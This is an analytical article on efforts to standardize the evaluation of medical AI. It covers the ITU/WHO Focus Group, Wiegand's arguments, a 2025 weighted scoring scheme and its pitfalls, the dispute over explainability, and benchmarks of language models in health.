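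The evaluation package grew out of the group's work on audits, which look at more than a single accuracy score. Fraunhofer HHI lists a 2020 paper on auditing machine learning for health (ML4H), *ML4H Auditing: From Paper to Practice*, from a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Luis Oala, then at HHI, was the first of its fifteen authors and Wiegand the last. Like the 2019 pilot, the audit work came from inside the Focus Group. Oala was also one of the two people in charge of the evaluation package, and the leaders of the topic groups on eye disease and neurological disorders were among the paper's co-authors.

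ITU calls the result a running platform with a "proof-of-concept" for assessing health AI. A proof of concept shows that the parts can work, which is useful to a ministry or hospital with its own programmers, because the code is public and anyone can adapt it. It is much less useful to a company that wants its product assessed, because the company would also need someone to operate the platform, hold a suitable secret test set and vouch for the score.

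### Why the work stayed unfinished

ITU writes in the final report that the work is "far from complete" and that the group did not address large language models because they became popular only when it was about to close. The omission matters most for uses such as symptom assessment, where people can now describe their complaints to a general chatbot. A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so one run through a test set is not enough to show how it behaves.

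ITU says progress was slow because it took time to build a community of experts and define the task properly. Wiegand's 2021 report fits this account. More than two and a half years in, he wrote that the group "expects to start seeing some real advance in the core issues", now that its structures and working methods were more stable.

The comparison with H.264 also somewhat supports the explanation. That standard took about five years from the call for proposals to approval, roughly as long as the Focus Group lasted. But the video experts already knew one another in 1998, and their proposals were easy to compare. Each topic group in health had to decide on the task, who could provide data, who would label them and what counted as a correct answer.

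Lack of time was probably not the only reason. The group kept adding topics, from 21 in early 2021 to 24 at the end, while volunteers did much of the work and existing groups were running out of time. Concentrating on two or three uses with good data might have produced a working benchmark sooner. But most participants would have had less reason to take part, and ITU stresses the breadth of the community as one of the group's achievements.

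### The Global Initiative on AI for Health

On 5 July 2023, before the Focus Group ended, ITU, WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) launched its successor, the Global Initiative on AI for Health (GI-AI4H). ITU describes three aims. "Enable" covers standards, guidance and governance, including the benchmarking documents inherited from the Focus Group. "Facilitate" covers sharing knowledge and pooling funds, and "implement" covers running programmes in individual countries, 12 to 18 of them in the first phase.

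The three agencies keep control through a nine-member steering committee, with three members from each agency, which makes the final decisions. A joint secretariat carries them out, and outside experts work in groups under a technical advisory group. The Focus Group, by contrast, had a chair from a research institute.

The initiative held its second meeting in Singapore in March 2025, with 40 people attending in person and 111 online. According to the meeting report (ITU, 2025), the working group on regulation planned to draft a template law by June 2025, drawing on an analysis of more than 60 jurisdictions. The data group was promoting Croissant, a standard way of describing data sets so that computers can find and load them. It also planned to test models across several health systems, but in the last and most expensive of four stages.

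The working group on evaluation was only just re-forming. It wanted to look beyond accuracy to clinical benefit, cost and how well a tool fits into a health service, and its members agreed to start from needs such as triage rather than from technologies such as chatbots. They also said that the group is "not positioned to certify or evaluate specific tools" and would give governments toolkits for doing so themselves. This is much less ambitious than the 2018 plan, in which a neutral platform would run the models and publish a ranking. It is also more realistic for a group still looking for donors.

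Six topic groups presented their work, and symptom assessment was not among them. The malaria group reported that its system, which photographs blood samples through a microscope with a smartphone, reached an AUC of 0.97 to 1.00. The AUC measures how well a model separates infected from uninfected samples, and at 1.00 every infected sample scores higher than every uninfected one. These results may well be correct, but they came from the team that built the system, which is the kind of evidence the Focus Group had set out to replace. The malaria group planned to standardize benchmarking, using platforms such as Codabench.

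The group on maternal and child health used a registry of 500,000 pregnancies in eight countries and found that models trained on data from several countries did better than models trained on data from one. The falls group collected 48 data sets from 23 countries and included 22 of the data sets in a joint analysis of how well body-worn and other sensors predict falls.

HHI remains involved. Weicken and Kassandra Karpathakis of the Gates Foundation presented the evaluation group's plans in Singapore, and ITU lists Wiegand and Wenzel among the participants without mentioning an office for either. HHI describes its earlier part only briefly, saying that its machine-learning group gave the Focus Group organizational and technical support, including advice on choosing representative data and making algorithms easier to interpret. ITU's records show a larger role. Wiegand chaired the Focus Group,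 Wenzel and Weicken ran the working group on operations, Weicken was also one of three co-chairs for clinical evaluation, and their colleague Monique Kuglitsch jointly led a part of the regulatory document.

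## Wiegand's public case for standardized evaluation and the test scheme of 2025

As chairman, Wiegand presented the Focus Group's work in many talks. In his slides he made two arguments for common standards in medical AI: standards let a technology spread around the world, as H.264 did, and a single test before release is not enough, because data change and developers retrain their systems. In 2025 he and six colleagues published a scheme that turns the many demands on a medical AI system into a score.

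### Standards as a way to spread

In January 2020 Wiegand showed a curve of internet traffic since 2003, labelled with H.264 and H.265. According to his ITU-hosted slides, H.264 accounted for 55% "of all bytes on the Internet" and H.265 for another 7%. He then asked how AI for health could scale worldwide in the same way, and pictured an app repository serving the whole world. In *Introduction to ITU/WHO Focus Group on AI for Health* (Wiegand, 2022), his slides for a December 2022 meeting in Douala, Cameroon, he made the case for standards without the video example, writing that a lack of internationally accepted standards was hampering progress.

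Wiegand took the 55% from a 2019 report by Encoding.com, a company that compresses video for media firms. The report covered the video that the company encoded for its customers in 2018, according to Streaming Media's *H.264 Continues to Dominate, and AV1 Is Looking for a Day Job* (2019). H.264 made up 82% of that output and H.265 made up 12%. These shares don't measure traffic, because a film that the company encodes once may reach ten viewers or ten million. YouTube and Facebook, both large users of a rival format called VP9, were not customers.

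The slides don't show how 82% became 55%. Wiegand may have multiplied by video's share of all traffic. A share of two thirds would turn 82% into 55%, but it would also turn 12% into 8%, not 7%. The 55% is therefore a rough estimate at best. It is much more certain that H.264 was the leading format. According to Streaming Learning Center, it still led with 58% in a later report by the encoding company Telestream.

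The curve is also weak evidence that standards caused the growth, since faster connections and smartphones arrived in the same years. Still, it's hard to see how video could have spread so widely if every phone maker had used its own format.

### How far the video comparison holds

H.264 lets devices work together. Each new television that can decode it gives broadcasters more reason to use it, and each new broadcast in H.264 makes those televisions more useful. This holds even if a better format exists, and even though conforming to H.264 does not guarantee a good picture.

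A medical benchmark, by contrast, measures quality. One hospital's tuberculosis software doesn't become more useful because another hospital has bought the same program. H.264's closer counterparts in medicine are standards for exchanging data, such as DICOM for medical images and FHIR for health records. ITU's *Clinical evaluation of AI for health* (2023), a Focus Group deliverable, recommends both but notes that a system can be "connected" to a hospital's computers without being properly integrated with them.

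A common test could also help medical AI spread by saving money. If regulators in thirty countries accepted the same test, a developer would not need thirty different ones. However, a model trained on patients in Berlin may make more mistakes in Zanzibar, whereas a video decoder produces the same pictures in both places. Countries can share the method and much of the software, but each may still need to run the test on its own patients.

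The comparison better fits how the video experts developed H.264, because they tested rival proposals on the same clips, which is much closer to what Wiegand wanted for medicine.

In *Introduction to ITU/WHO Focus Group on AI for Health*, his slides for the Helsinki meeting of September 2022, Wiegand (2022) called healthcare "much more complex and critical" than other areas where AI had succeeded, and gave advertising and entertainment as examples. He did not include video compression, but the remark applies there too, because a missed tumour can kill a patient while a badly coded block spoils only a fraction of a second of film. These higher stakes make standards more valuable in medicine but also harder to write.

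### Why one test is not enough

According to the January 2020 slides, AI projects typically assumed that developers could train a system once, test it and then use it indefinitely, and that the relation between input and correct output was fixed. The speed-limit sign on the same slide nearly meets the second assumption, because a picture of a 30 km/h sign will mean the same next year.

Wiegand said real systems differ because the data change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner, and because the right output can depend on earlier decisions, including those the system influenced. If a model warns that certain patients are about to develop sepsis and doctors treat them at once, fewer of them fall ill, so the warnings look like false alarms in the hospital's records. Retraining the model on those records may make it classify such patients as safe.

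As a remedy, Wiegand proposed a loop in which developers collect new data, retrain the system and test it again before putting it back into use. In Douala he added "ongoing evaluation & monitoring" to the list of requirements for quality assurance.

Retesting an unchanged model on the same test set will give the same score, even if the patients have changed. Only new cases can show whether the model has become less accurate for current patients. After retraining, the old test set is useful again because it shows which cases the new version gets wrong that the old one got right. For example, if the old version got 880 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 890, that gain of ten could consist of 40 cases newly right and 30 newly wrong. If those 30 come from one group of patients, doctors need to know before they rely on the update.

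The argument is sound, but following it makes testing more expensive because each round needs a new secret test set. Some of the Focus Group's topic groups had trouble obtaining even one.

### From requirements to a score

*Künstliche Intelligenz auf dem Prüfstand* ("Artificial intelligence under scrutiny"), published in 2025, sets out a scheme for testing medical AI. Ma and Weicken wrote it with Frederik Pahde, Katharina Weitz, Sebastian Lapuschkin, Wojciech Samek and Wiegand, who is listed last.

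1. Collect the requirements. Some come from law, such as the EU's rules on medical devices and its AI Act, and some from clinical practice. Users have their own. With a program that checks medical images, a doctor may want a second opinion with reasons she can follow, while hospital managers may want comparable data on every diagnosis. Patients want someone to explain the result clearly.
2. Turn the requirements into quality criteria for the AI system, such as accuracy, robustness, fairness and usability.
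3. Keep the criteria that an existing tool can measure. These become the test criteria.
4. Choose metrics for each criterion and the conditions under which to measure them, such as particular subgroups of the data or unusual cases.
5. Compare each result with a reference value, which may be a gold standard or a target set by an expert panel.
6. Award points for every threshold the system exceeds, using weights fixed in advance, and add them up.

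The third step has a cost. A requirement that nobody can yet measure drops out of the score, however important it is.

For the clinical requirements, Ma and colleagues draw on *Clinical evaluation of AI for health*, which the Focus Group numbered DEL7.4. Weicken's co-chairs in the working group behind it were Naomi Lee of the British institute NICE and Shubhanan Upadhyay of Ada Health, and ITU lists Wiegand among the many contributors. DEL7.4 divides evaluation into four phases:

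- *Purpose and suitability.* Evaluators establish what problem the system should solve, for which patients, and whether AI is the best way to solve it. For a sepsis warning system, they need to know the age groups and whether it is meant for intensive care.
- *Algorithmic validation.* They run the model on data it has not seen, commonly from other hospitals, and compare it with current practice, which often means a health professional doing the same task.
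- *Clinical validation.* They study the whole system in patient care, with a suitable comparison and a meaningful outcome.
- *Ongoing monitoring.* After release, they track performance and effects on patients, and investigate errors.

Ethics and cost-effectiveness matter in all four phases, and evaluators can carry out some steps together.

The benchmark proposed in 2018 belongs to the second phase, as does most of what the 2025 scheme scores. Ma and colleagues warn that systems can do well in the laboratory and fail in another clinic or country, possibly harming patients. They cite a 2020 field study by Beede and colleagues of a deep-learning system that clinics used to detect diabetic retinopathy. Such a system could fail if a busy clinic took darker photographs than any in the test set, or had no time to repeat a poor one. A score from step 6 would not reveal either problem unless the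 test included it as a condition.

### The four criteria of Project 540

Ma and colleagues illustrate the scheme with Project 540, a feasibility study on AI that diagnoses heart conditions from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. HHI carried it out for BSI, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The study used four criteria:

| Criterion | How the testers assess it |
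|---|---|
| Performance | Suitable metrics on unaltered data |
| Robustness | Suitable metrics on data with added disturbances |
| Uncertainty | Probabilities, and how much the output varies over several simulations of the model |
| Explainability | Methods that show what a prediction depends on |

One way to measure uncertainty is Monte Carlo dropout, in which testers run the same input several times, each time switching off a random part of the network. If the answers vary a lot, the model's uncertainty is high.

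According to BSI's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Diagnostic and Prognosis Systems*, HHI adjusted the requirements after feedback from clinicians and technical experts. BSI also notes that no generally used testing tools existed for such systems. The project was thus a prototype, and the authors' own institute ran it.

The four criteria omit fairness and usability. Testers can partly cover fairness by measuring performance separately for each group of patients. Usability is harder to add because testers would have to watch people work with the system.

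### How a failing system can score 90

The total in the sixth step is

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each w is the number of points for one test, and p is 1 if the system exceeds that test's threshold and 0 if it doesn't.

In an invented example, a program looks for a dangerous heart rhythm in ECGs, and a hospital will buy it if it scores at least 80 out of 100.

| Test | Required | Measured | Points available | Points earned |
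|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all patients | 0.90 | 0.93 | 25 | 25 |
| Sensitivity, patients with pacemakers | 0.90 | 0.62 | 10 | 0 |
| Specificity, all patients | 0.85 | 0.91 | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity, noisy recordings | 0.85 | 0.88 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of errors marked as uncertain | 0.70 | 0.75 | 15 | 15 |
| Agreement with cardiologists on the relevant part of the ECG | 0.60 | 0.66 | 10 | 10 |
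| Total | | | 100 | 90 |

The program passes comfortably, although it misses 38% of the dangerous rhythms in patients with pacemakers. If these patients make up 5% of those with the condition, the program finds about 95% of cases in everyone else, so its overall sensitivity still looks good.

If the hospital gives the pacemaker test w points and shrinks the other weights in proportion, the program's total becomes 100 − w, so it passes as long as w is no more than 20. At 30 points, the same program scores 70 and fails.

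All-or-nothing points can also rank a safer program below a more dangerous one. If a rival program reached 0.91 for pacemaker patients but only 0.84 on noisy recordings, with every other result the same, it would lose 20 points for missing one threshold by 0.01. Its total would be 80, ten points below the more dangerous program's.

A mandatory minimum would solve this. If the hospital rejects any program with a sensitivity below 0.80 in any group tested, the first program fails whatever the weights are, and the rival passes. The scheme allows for such a rule. In the caption to their diagram, Ma and colleagues describe the thresholds as values a model must reach to pass, which could mean that a model fails if it misses even one. But they then add up points across all metrics and conditions without saying what total is enough to pass.

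Users can adapt the weights to their needs, which makes sense because a clinic for pacemaker patients has different priorities from a sports doctor. The scheme specifies that the weights are fixed before the test, which is important because anyone who can set them afterwards can largely choose the winner.

### The dispute over explainability

The main case for explainability is that a model can get the right answer for the wrong reason. Ma and colleagues give the example of a model that detects skin cancer in photographs. A relevance map, which colours each part of an image according to how much it influenced the prediction, shows that the model used both the mark on the skin and the ruler next to it.

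Rulers can appear more often in training images that show cancer, for instance if doctors mostly measure the marks that worry them, and a model may learn to rely on the rulers even though they are not a sign of cancer. The paper calls this the "Clever Hans effect", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from people around it. A secret test set from the same clinics might well contain the same rulers, in which case the model would score well on the test but could fail elsewhere.

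A relevance map explains a single prediction. With newer methods, a tester can look for concepts inside the model and check, for example, whether it represents irregular borders, which doctors use as a warning sign of melanoma, and whether it relies on them. Developers can also try to remove unwanted behaviour with a procedure called Reveal2Revise. They identify the behaviour, find the part of the model that encodes it, make the model unlearn it, and then check that the behaviour is gone and that the model still works well.

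According to Ma and colleagues, the ethicist Alex John London objected in 2019 that medical decisions are not always transparent even without AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and an experienced radiologist can't always say what made a scan look suspicious. If medicine accepts this because the results are good, it seems inconsistent to demand more transparency from a program with equally good results.

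Ma and colleagues reply that using AI nobody can understand is neither legally feasible nor ethically desirable. But they cite no legal provision to support this, and they don't explain why a patient should prefer an understandable program to a more accurate one.

The ruler example is a better answer to London. It shows that explanations help testers find errors that an accuracy score can miss, and for this purpose it doesn't matter whether human doctors can explain themselves. But the example doesn't prove that every program needs to be explainable. Once the explanation had led testers to suspect the ruler, they could also have caught the problem by photographing the same skin with and without it.

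Samek and Wiegand also have a stake in the question. Samek helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation, a well-known method for making relevance maps, with Binder and Klauschen, who supplied the algorithm and the images for the 2019 pilot. Wiegand is a co-author of a later method that works with concepts. As with HHI's video proposals, the inventors of a tool are helping to write the test that would require it. Others should therefore check how reliably the tool finds errors, although its inventors' involvement is no reason to reject it.

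### Models that answer in free text

Project 540 tested programs built for a narrow task. Large language models, which the Focus Group left aside, are harder to fit into the scheme. A program that reads ECGs has one task, whereas a chatbot may have to explain a diagnosis, summarize a patient's file or decide whether chest pain is an emergency. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, argue that methods designed for single tasks don't work well when a model has hundreds or thousands of possible tasks. All but two of the paper's authors work for Google, which sells large language models.

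Their approach partly resembles the 2025 scheme. They choose typical uses, such as checking symptoms, and identify the risks of each. They then assess accuracy, safety and usefulness, with pass marks and weights that depend on the clinical risk. The arithmetic of the 2025 scheme would work here too, but it is difficult to get reliable numbers to put into it.

Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues combine three evaluation methods. Multiple-choice questions are cheap and have clear answers, but they are unrealistic and may have leaked into the training data. A second AI model can grade many free-text answers, but such graders tend to favour long answers and answers similar to their own. Experts give the most realistic judgment, but they are slow, and two physicians commonly differ in their ratings by 30 to 40% or more. Such differences can decide the result when points are all-or-nothing. If the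 threshold is 80 acceptable answers out of 100 and one doctor accepts 84 while another accepts 76, the model gets full points under the first doctor's ratings and none under the second's.

*InclusionMed* tested 22 language models, and their ranking depends heavily on how the benchmarks are weighted. Its index gives five benchmarks equal weight, so the two that test reasoning make up 40% of the total and the three that test agency (carrying out tasks) make up 60%. Gemini 4 Argon comes first with 49.1 points, and GPT-6 Astra is fourth with 45.1. If reasoning counted for 75%, GPT-6 Astra would come first with about 53 points, narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5.

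As in the invented example, a good overall score can also hide a low score in one area. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranks sixth overall, but on one of the five benchmarks it scored only 21.0 for safety and ethics, while the median of the top ten models was 48.8.

Another of the benchmarks, PhysicianBench, applies a strict version of the mandatory minimum. It has 100 cases with 670 checkpoints, and a model succeeds in a case only if it passes every checkpoint in it. The ten top-ranked models failed 912 of their 6,700 checkpoints, so their average score would be about 86% if each checkpoint counted separately. If the failures were spread at random over cases with 6 or 7 checkpoints each, the models would complete only about 38% of cases without a mistake. Failures probably cluster in the harder cases, which would raise that figure. Even so, a hospital would learn much more from the share of cases completed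 without a mistake than from the 86%.

*InclusionMed* includes no benchmark meant mainly for patients and the public, because none met its criteria. A hospital choosing a chatbot for patients would have to build much of its own test.

Wiegand's argument for retesting applies at least as strongly to these models. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues point out that people change how they phrase their questions as they get used to a model, so the questions can come to differ from those in the test even if the patients and the model stay the same.
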